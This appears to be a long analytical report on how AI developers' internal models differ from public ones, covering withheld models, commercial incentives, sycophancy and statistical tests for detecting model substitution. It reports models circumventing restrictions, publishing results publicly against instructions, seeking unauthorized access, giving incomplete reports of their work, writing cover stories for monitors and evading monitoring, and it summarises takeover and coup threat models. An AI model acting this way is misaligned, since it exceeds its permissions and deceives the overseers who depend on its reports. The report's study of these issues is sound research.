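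*ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, summarises an essay of 30 November in which OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promises to publish its progress over time. If the figures include unreleased models, outsiders could use them to estimate how far ahead of the public models the ones used by the company's staff are. They could not use the figures to tell whether those models report their work truthfully, because a model can predict text very well and still give a false account of what it did.

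### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, makes the strongest claim about the size of the lead. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything the two companies had released. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be sold safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

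Mills points to some public signs of this power. A mathematician at Anthropic, helped by a research version of Claude that customers cannot use, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical results.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but all of them are anonymous, and the article mostly treats the two companies together. Readers can't tell which models a source had in mind or whether that person had used them. Alarmed people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is a much bigger claim than Anthropic's "somewhat more capable" in August. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in the meantime, so both descriptions can be accurate only if its internal models improved considerably faster than its public ones. The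 sources may also have been thinking mainly of OpenAI, or of models still in training.

In the replies Axios quotes, OpenAI and Anthropic don't dispute the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants the public to hear from the employees directly. Testimony from named employees about particular models would be far better evidence than the article offers.

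The companies' own disclosures establish that staff have had newer and more capable models before customers did, by several weeks in some cases and several months in others. Only the anonymous sources support the claim that the gap is very large.

### Whether the withheld models behaved better

Mythos Preview gives some support to the idea that the newest model, having had the latest training, is also the best behaved. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it appeared to be the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. For much of the period when only staff and a few partners had Mythos, customers were using Opus 4.6. According to NDTV, Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent emails without authorisation to complete a task, and that in internal pilot use it had aggressively acquired login credentials. Staff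 therefore probably had a somewhat more careful model than customers for a few weeks, as a side effect of having the newer one. The evidence for this is Anthropic's own testing.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. In the model's system card, Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because people hire skilled guides for harder climbs. A more capable model similarly gets harder tasks and wider access.

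The length of a task has a similar effect. Suppose each action a model takes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overstepping its instructions, independent of its other actions. Over 100 actions, the chance that it oversteps at least once is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1 percent. Over 10,000 actions, it is about 63 percent. Staff who give a model long assignments could therefore see many more failures than customers who ask it short questions, even if both groups use the same model. A fair comparison of reliability has to use the same tasks and permissions.

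Longer tasks do not fully explain what happened with OpenAI's mathematics model. According to the company's account in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, earlier OpenAI models "would simply stop and return to the user" when they hit a restriction, while the new one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, researchers had told the model to share its test results only on the company's internal messaging system, and it published them on a public website. In this direct comparison between generations, the newer, more capable model was worse at doing what people had asked.

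The model also gave incomplete reports. The Indian Express describes a task in which the model tried to gain access to other entrants' private solutions. Its report mentioned a few isolated steps but never made clear that it had sought unauthorized access. The employee-only honesty instruction in Claude Code targeted the same kind of misleading report.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these faults. Its 20 July disclosure, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), says they emerged during limited internal use, after which the company paused access. OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it, and made the model's actions more visible to users. It then restored limited access for staff. The repaired version may be much more reliable,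 but OpenAI's account is the only evidence for this. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the company for its candour and for taking the model offline, but doubts that monitoring will work for long if the model still tends to evade restrictions and keeps getting better at it.

OpenAI announced the model's Erdős result in May, two months before the public learned about the model's faults. Transformer points out that the announcement didn't mention misalignment, although the incident on the public website had apparently already happened. A company has an obvious reason to announce a mathematical breakthrough quickly, so outsiders who judge internal models by such announcements will tend to overestimate how well the models behave.

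Other evidence suggests that this model was not an isolated case. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a journalist in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". GPT-6.1 Astra's reported fault was also a failure to stay within limits. The people who spoke to Mills said that some of the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning, or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, so a false account could hide other faults too.

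Released models can have this problem too. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just put on sale, was better at avoiding monitoring than its predecessors. Customers who upgraded may have received a model that was more capable but harder to check. More capable models seem to be harder to check whether or not they are on sale.

The known cases are also a skewed sample, because companies withhold some models for breaking rules, and well-behaved internal models are rarely reported. We can't infer from these cases how reliable the average internal model is, but they do show that staff can be using a model that is more capable than anything on sale and still worse at following instructions.

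Outside evidence is only beginning to appear. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation yet. OpenAI has also agreed to let outside assessors study its models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the claims that one assessor, Apollo Research, will examine, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A clear answer would help show how safe internal models are, but not how often they make smaller false statements, such as reporting that a test passed when it didn't.

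None of these cases shows a company giving staff a more honest version of a model than the one it sells. The Mythos Preview case suggests that staff can temporarily have more reliable models simply because they get new ones first. But the case of OpenAI's mathematics model suggests that early access can also mean using a model before its developer has found and fixed its faults.

### Different safeguards for staff and customers

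During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI models running without their usual guardrails broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the models was unreleased. Such tests often use helpful-only models, but employees don't necessarily use the same versions for their everyday work.

Anthropic's August report documents a gap in safeguards that was much larger in volume. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had put the classifiers on its public models in May 2025, so its contractors used Claude for eleven months without a protection that applied to the public. The missing filter would not have made the model's answers on other subjects any more accurate or honest.

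Internal versions also have more access to a company's systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's statement of 18 November, reports that staff can connect internally deployed models to more of the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure. With this access, a mistake or an unauthorised action can do more damage than in a customer's chat window.

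OpenAI has added controls on the models it keeps inside the company. After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. For models in internal use, it relies more on real-time monitoring, especially for data leaks and attempts to bypass restrictions.

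Public safeguards mainly restrict what users can get from the model, while many internal safeguards restrict what the model can do to the company and the outside world. An employee could therefore get fewer refusals than a customer but be monitored more closely. Comparing refusal rates would not detect this monitoring, and could make the internal version seem to have fewer safeguards than it does.

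### The dispute over keeping the strongest models internal

People who favour withholding the strongest models worry about misuse and loss of control. Anyone can buy a released model, including people who want to break into computer systems. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. If a developer cannot reliably control a model in its own tests, it would have even less control once customers were using it.

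OpenAI made this argument in February 2019, when it decided not to release its language model GPT-2 because the model could write convincing fake news. Some researchers considered that a wise precaution, but others dismissed it as publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is, so the claim needs specific results to support it. The Decoder considers the evidence for Mythos Preview much stronger than it was for GPT-2.

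Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the risks of using it inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Transformer gives several reasons why internal use can be dangerous. An employee could misuse a model that has few restrictions, or outsiders could steal it. Models also write much of the code that companies use to build their successors, and an unreliable one could distort experiments or hide inconvenient results. Such faults would be hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

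*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models is itself a danger. In the post's simplified scenario, a company uses an AI system internally to build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor, which seizes power if it is able and inclined to, and otherwise starts work on the next model. By the time of release, the internal system has already shaped the successor's goals, so a safety check just before release would be too late. A model capable of taking over might be able to appear safe or escape, and competition would push the company to release it anyway.

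The post also argues that secrecy leaves society less time to understand and respond to AI progress, because only one company and a few officials can see how fast it is happening. It adds that only a few people can use the strongest tools, while outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models. The author therefore recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. A footnote suggests that companies release models nearly able to automate AI research to the public before using them for that research internally.

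The author takes the opposing arguments seriously and is "far from confident" in the conclusion. Delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term, especially for biological weapons, which may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. The author guesses that over a period of years it becomes unclear whether delay helps, and that in the long run it probably does harm. If most of the danger eventually comes from new technologies that superintelligent systems develop, how well society has handled the arrival of those systems will matter more than particular defences against biological or cyber attacks. The author thinks the biggest drawback of early release is plausibly faster AI development elsewhere, since rivals could use the model for research or train their own models on its answers. Restrictions on such work, like those Anthropic placed on Fable, could reduce this effect.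 Delaying a release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use.

The incidents of 2026 support one premise of this argument, that serious trouble can begin well before a model goes on sale, but they don't show that an earlier release would have prevented any of it. OpenAI found the faults in its mathematics model because a limited group was using it under supervision, and an immediate release would have exposed customers to them. The author accepts that internal use can help a company judge a model's alignment, but would prefer the first trials to take place somewhere less sensitive than AI research. On this evidence, the case against withholding a model is weak when the delay is a few weeks of supervised testing, but much stronger when staff spend months using the model to build its successor.

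OpenAI's essay of 30 November addresses part of this concern by proposing shared standards for AI companies. A developer could pass a given level of capability only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. At the first level, the focus would be on whether people can still monitor the models. Because the standards would apply to development, a company could not meet them merely by keeping a model internal.

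Some people in the debate favour a compromise. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises the Axios report, describes a plan to offer the strongest models only through specialised products for business, science and mathematics. The AI Futures post argues that limited access loses most of the benefits of a public release, because wide use reveals a model's real abilities. Customers of a specialised product could check whether a proof was valid or a program worked, but they would have much less opportunity to find out how the underlying model behaves on other tasks, or whether it is more truthful than the general-purpose models they can buy.

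## Why a developer might tune the two versions differently, and why it might not

The known gaps between staff and public versions came from trials, security decisions and mistakes. A developer could also have commercial or strategic reasons to keep the better version for itself. Most of these reasons would lead it to give staff a more capable model, or one with fewer safeguards. Two of them, the cost of serving a model and customers' preference for agreeable answers, lead most directly to a less reliable public version.

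### Serving cost

A model that checks its work writes more words, and every word takes machine time. The developer bears the cost of that time when customers pay a flat monthly fee, but earns more from longer answers when they pay by the token, so it is most tempted to cut back on checking for subscriptions and free accounts.

Staff use also takes up machines that could be serving customers. But when checking saves an employee an hour of chasing a false result, the company gets the whole benefit, whereas it benefits from saving a customer an hour only if the customer notices and stays.

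A mild example is Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium. Anthropic mentioned long waits and heavy token use, and noted that the medium setting made customers' usage allowances last longer. Customers said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and turn it down for simple tasks. Anthropic then set the default to "xhigh", a level above high, for Opus 4.7 and to high for its other models. Anthropic didn't say in its postmortem which setting its own staff had been using.

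Anthropic had earlier written, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which traced a wave of complaints to three bugs. One bug involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes left out the most probable one. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Efforts to serve a model cheaply can therefore make the public version worse without anyone intending it. The denial relies on Anthropic's word, and it covers changes in response to demand rather than a lasting choice of cheaper settings.

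### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. A company that wants customers to come back every day may profit from a flattering model, but it gains nothing by flattering its own engineers, who need to know when their code is wrong.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this can go wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

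OpenAI had trained the update by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

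A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the total reward is R = (1 − w)Q + wA, where Q is an answer's quality, A is its approval score and w is the weight on approval. With invented scores, a frank answer has Q = 0.8 and A = 0.4, and a flattering one has Q = 0.6 and A = 0.9. The frank answer's reward is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so the flattering answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds about 0.29. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.35 would make training favour the flattering answer, even if nobody at the company wanted flattery.

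OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the problem, and none of them tracked sycophancy specifically. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

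OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but news reports suggest that the internal warning was more specific. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found the chosen candidate, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of the investigation, cites four employees who said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. On either account, OpenAI gave users' reactions more weight than its own testers' doubts.

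In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The most important change was that deception, hallucination and poor reliability could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. Previously, OpenAI had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress, while the tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. A model could therefore have passed the safety review while telling ordinary users what they wanted to hear.

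OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT's users generally and withdrew it within days, so this was not a case of staff keeping a better version. But the episode shows that training for customers' approval can make a model less truthful, and that a developer can release the result despite its own testers' doubts.

More recent models also vary in how much they flatter, even between the consumer app and the API of the same product. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared the apps and APIs of ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had judged every poster to be at fault. Another model scored the answers for validating the poster, softening criticism and accepting the poster's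 view of the situation.

The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, with odds ratios as high as 7.56. If 40 percent of API answers were sycophantic, that ratio would mean about 83 percent in the app. DeepSeek was a large exception in a separate test, which presented both sides of the same conflict and counted how often a model told both parties they were right. It did this for 43 percent of the pairs in its app and 82.3 percent through its API.

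Both routes are public, so the study is not evidence of what staff receive. It also couldn't control every setting in the apps. But Klem and Peters suggest a plausible cause, that developers add instructions to make their apps warm and supportive. An employee using a plainer interface could then get franker answers even if nobody planned it.

Evidence also suggests that customers don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and gifts, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the choice the person was already leaning towards. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, the difference rose to 59 points. People found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and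 there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

The researchers also sent the opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. They suggest that existing models may already flatter about as much as users like. They didn't offer participants a chatbot franker than the ordinary one, so the experiment doesn't show whether customers would prefer less flattery. Short decisions in an experiment may also be a poor guide to what people prefer over months of personal conversations. Still, the results suggest that companies benefit commercially from flattery only up to a point.

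### Misuse, liability and copying

A developer knows its employees and can discipline them, but it knows little about most of its customers. Kwon and Casper argue that this lets a company accept the risks of weaker safeguards internally in exchange for better performance. Their argument is a good explanation for giving staff fewer refusals but a poor one for giving customers less truthful answers, which would expose the company to complaints and perhaps lawsuits.

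The incentives may even favour customers. Stix and colleagues write that companies have good reason to make a model safe and reliable before a wide release, because this protects their reputation and makes the product more useful, but that these incentives are weaker for internal use. An employee can put up with a rough early model that would cause a scandal if millions of people used it. Their argument dates from April 2025 and is largely theoretical, but the case of OpenAI's faulty mathematics model fits it.

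Fear of blame might still lead a developer to train the public version to hedge on medical or legal questions even when the evidence is clear. A staff version that answered plainly would be more reliable in one respect, because it would express doubt only when there was a reason for it.

A developer might also worry about rivals, because accurate answers make better training material for a competitor's model. It can try to block suspected copying, or it can make answers less helpful for the work it wants to hinder, as Anthropic did with its first safeguards on Fable 5. Stix and colleagues expect that companies might go further and keep their strongest systems off the market to stop competitors from using them. Making the public version less honest across the board would be an odd way to hinder rivals, because it would also harm every paying customer.

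### Private advantage

A company might also earn more by using a model than by selling it. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and Stix and colleagues describe how a company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions by running its own AI systems. Developing the next model before competitors do could be worth much more than the revenue from customers.

Well before 2026, AI developers sometimes had better models than the public for months at a time. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. These gaps were in capability, and caution may explain part of the delay.

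Reliability is especially valuable in research, because an assistant that reports a failed experiment as a success can mislead a whole team. This gives a developer a strong reason to make its own research assistant truthful, but it is a reason to withhold the same improvement from customers only if they are also competitors.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case of private advantage: a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company or a government, using AI to seize power. People who try to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. If AI systems can do that work, a small group needs far fewer willing people.

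Exclusive access is one of three dangers the report describes. A few people could use the strongest systems to plan strategy, break into computers, persuade the public or design weapons, while everyone else lacked comparable systems for defense. The other two dangers are AI workers openly loyal to one leader and AI systems with secret loyalties that ordinary testing would not reveal. The report recommends rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another. Stix and colleagues also warn that a company could use internal AI to accumulate power unnoticed and disrupt democratic government.

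For exclusive access to have this effect, the lead must be very large, the model must obey, and governments and rivals must fail to respond in time. A lead of a few weeks, a model that is only "somewhat more capable", or an assistant that merely reports its test results more honestly would not be enough. The argument is mainly about capability and safeguards, and it becomes more serious if AI research speeds up enough to turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability.

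### What discourages a gap

Maintaining two variants takes more work than maintaining one. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chips and has to validate each infrastructure change on all of them. Serving a second set of weights on every kind would raise the number of combinations to validate from three to six. This extra work is a much stronger reason against training a separate model than against adding a paragraph to the staff prompt.

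Using the same version as customers also helps a company's employees find faults. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, which protects privacy but makes bugs harder to reproduce. Employees can freely examine the bugs they run into in their own work. They still miss some, such as the 2026 bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which got past both automated tests and staff use.

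A company that secretly kept a more honest version would also risk leaks. One packaging mistake exposed Claude Code's employee instructions within hours, and more than two dozen people talked to Axios about unreleased models. A difference in post-training would be harder to expose than instructions, which are easy to understand and quote, because demonstrating it would require internal documents, test results or access to both models. But the employees who built the more honest version would know about it, and news that a company had reserved honesty for itself would do more damage than news of an unreleased feature.

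Competition discourages a gap between the two versions only if customers can tell that something is wrong. When Claude Code's users noticed weaker work and complained, Anthropic restored the higher effort setting and reset subscribers' usage limits. A programmer can test whether code works, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a family quarrel has no such test and may prefer the flattering answer.

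### When checking pays

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a developer could decide differently for staff and customers. Suppose an ordinary task costs the developer 50 cents to serve. A checking step adds 20 cents and cuts the share of tasks with an error from 8 percent to 3 percent.

Checking pays when d × L > s × c, where d is the fall in the error rate, L is what one error costs the developer, s is the proportional rise in serving cost, and c is the original serving cost. If d is 0.05 and s × c is $0.20, L must be more than $4.

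Suppose an error by the staff version wastes 20 minutes of an engineer's time. At $150 an hour, that costs the developer $50. An error by the public version costs the developer money mainly when a customer leaves. Suppose each customer represents $600 in future profit. If customers have no good alternative and one error in 600 drives a customer away, the average cost is $1 per error. If a rival offers a more reliable model and one error in 50 drives a customer away, the average cost rises to $12.

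| Users | Cost of one error to the developer | Saving per task from checking | Extra serving cost per task | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $50 | $2.50 | $0.20 | Check |
| Customers without a good alternative | $1 | $0.05 | $0.20 | Don't check |
| Customers with a reliable alternative | $12 | $0.60 | $0.20 | Check |

Competition makes checking worthwhile for the developer once more than one error in 150 loses a customer. But if customers notice only a tenth of the errors, the $12 falls to $1.20, and checking saves the developer just 6 cents per task, which is less than it costs. False reports of success are probably among the errors customers miss, since they stop people from looking for the error.

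The developer could also sell the checking step. If an error costs a customer $50 too, the check is worth $2.50 per task to that customer. At a price of 50 cents, the customer would gain $2 and the developer would earn 30 cents after its extra cost. A developer that keeps the check for its staff gives up this profit, so it has less reason to keep the check secret for long. It might still not sell the check if customers wouldn't believe in the benefit, if a flat subscription left no easy way to charge for it, or if it wanted to keep the check from rivals.

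### Withholding, neglect and different needs

A developer intentionally withholds an improvement if it knows the improvement would help customers, could provide it at an acceptable cost, and decides not to. A gap between the two versions can also come from neglect, when nobody notices a fault in the public version or gets around to extending a fix to it. Sometimes staff and customers need different things. Anthropic's engineers need access to private code, for example, and a customer may want a longer explanation than an engineer who already knows the project.

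Users' different needs can justify having one version check its work more than the other, because checking takes time and some tasks aren't worth the wait. They're hardly a reason for the versions to differ in whether they admit that they didn't check, since beginners and experts both need to know about skipped checks and failed tests.

No one can tell from the outputs alone which explanation is right. Claude Code's honesty rules could have been part of a staged rollout, a fix that someone forgot to extend, or an advantage that Anthropic chose to keep. Dated test results and records of who made each decision would be much better evidence.

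## Testing from outside whether two sets of answers come from the same model

Outputs can, however, show whether two versions differ at all. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. The task is to decide, using a batch of answers from each of two sources, whether both batches came from the same distribution, which is the full range of answers a model might give to a prompt and the probability of each. One answer from each source is not enough, because a model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time.

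### A test worked by hand

The tester sends each of several prompts to both sources many times. The settings must match, especially the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. At temperature 1, the model picks each word with the probability it has calculated, while near 0 it almost always picks the most likely word.

The tester then measures how far apart the two batches are. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

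MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the first source, y and y′ are two answers from the second, k is a score for how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, so the result is close to zero. One simple score, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions where two answers have the same token. For example, "The sky is blue" and "The sea is blue" match at three of four positions.

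Suppose a tester asks each source four times to name a colour. Source A answers blue, blue, blue, green, and source B answers green, green, green, blue. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Source A's answers form six pairs, of which three match, so the average score is 0.5. Source B's average is also 0.5. Sixteen pairs take one answer from each source, and six of them match, so their average is 0.375. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

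To find out whether 0.25 is a lot, the tester shuffles the labels. If one model produced all eight answers, it makes no difference which ones carry the label A. There are 70 ways to deal the eight answers into two groups of four:

| Blue answers in the first group | Number of ways | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 or 1 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |

(Estimates from small samples can fall below zero.) In 34 of the 70 cases, the distance is at least 0.25. This share, 0.49, is the p-value. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. If A had answered blue four times and B green four times, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029. More answers can also lower the p-value. With 40 from each source in the original proportions, it would be below 1 in 10,000. With samples that large, the tester tries a random selection of shuffles instead of all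 of them.

The tester declares a difference if the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance, usually 5 percent. That level is the rate of false alarms when the sources are identical. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given kind, so a test with low power will often find no difference even when the models differ.

### Model Equality Testing

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this method to companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the researchers could produce a trustworthy reference sample themselves.

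The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, either by lowering the numerical precision or by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a provider recognise its own text. They used 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5 percent significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones.

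In the trial most relevant to a gap between internal and public versions, the researchers gave a small Llama model extra training on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. After a single pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Separate post-training can therefore leave traces in answers on unrelated subjects, so a tester doesn't need to guess what the developer changed.

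In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) at nine companies. Eleven of them, or 35 percent, differed from Meta's weights. The rules favoured the providers. An endpoint could pass by matching either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights, and it failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests found a difference at the 1 percent significance level. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

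An endpoint that differs from the reference isn't necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained about 39 percent of the variation in the gap between their scores. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model entirely, was, but sample answers suggest that it mainly gave less varied text. A different temperature setting could cause that even if the weights were the same.

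### Small changes and mixed traffic

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined whether subtler or deliberately hidden substitutions can be detected. They trained text classifiers to tell four models from compressed copies of the same models. Accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers had earlier told different models apart about 98 percent of the time. Asking the models to identify themselves did not help either. They usually gave the correct family name and developer, but fewer than 5 percent of questions about size or precision got a reliable answer, and a system prompt could make a model claim to be another company's.

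Their results for the MMD test were less encouraging than those of Gao and colleagues. For smaller models compressed to 8 bits, power was usually close to 5 percent, so the test reported a difference about as often as it would for identical models. The higher median in the earlier study included coarser changes, such as 4-bit weights and watermarks, which probably explains part of the discrepancy.

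The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5 percent again when the provider used the compressed model for only 20 percent of the answers. Power falls because, if a share m of one source's answers comes from a second model, MMD² is m² times what it would be under complete substitution. At 20 percent, the tester has to detect an MMD² only 4 percent as large.

Mixtures also arise by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A staged rollout that had reached a sixth of customers would be similarly hard to detect in pooled answers.

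A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Well-known benchmarks are especially easy to recognise, so testers have reason to use ordinary-looking prompts and change them often.

### Fingerprints

Newer methods use prompts that models are known to answer differently, and store each model's answers as a fingerprint. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and the options they pick most often vary from one model to the next.

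The audit asks five such questions 50 times each. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the counts with the stored fingerprint and gives a p-value. The audit then combines the five values p₁ to p₅ in a way that lets one strong result stand out:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and the overall p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π

If four of the five questions show no sign of a difference and have p-values of 0.5, each contributes zero to T. If the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, T is about 64 and the overall p-value is about 0.005. A simple average of the five p-values would have been about 0.4, hiding the difference on the fifth question.

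Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each posing as each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. In simulations, the researchers could also use the fingerprints to identify which model was answering and estimate its share of the requests.

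Fang, Feng and colleagues' fingerprint, *KBF* (2026), identifies a model by its recall of facts at the edge of its knowledge, which one model recalls reliably and another doesn't. It detected all 155 substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms on genuine endpoints. They then checked 28 endpoints run by unofficial resellers and found that seven didn't match the model advertised. Most of the seven were advertised as expensive Claude models.

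This fingerprint still worked when the software around the model changed, which is useful for catching a reseller but could be a disadvantage when looking for a more honest staff version. Two models post-trained separately from the same original may know almost the same facts, so a fingerprint based on knowledge might match both, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Such high success rates also need checking on fresh cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to identify model families from the number of tokens an API counts in a prompt, and its method was perfect on the cases used to develop it. On cases set aside for a final check, the method gave a result for only half, and within that half it recognised only half of the related pairs. The study had fixed its thresholds before looking at these cases; otherwise the failure could easily have gone unnoticed.

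### Following one endpoint over time

A tester who has no second source can compare an endpoint's current output with its past output. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the leading candidates along with the chosen token, and these contain much more information than the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token, and record these log probabilities. They measure the distance between two periods by averaging the absolute differences in the candidates' mean log probabilities, then shuffle the period labels as before to get a p-value.

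Checking an endpoint every hour this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Changes made with LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that alters the weights far less, were harder to detect. Anthropic reportedly used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, among other methods, for its invisible restrictions on Fable 5, so developers already have a practical way to change a model's behaviour that is harder for this test to detect.

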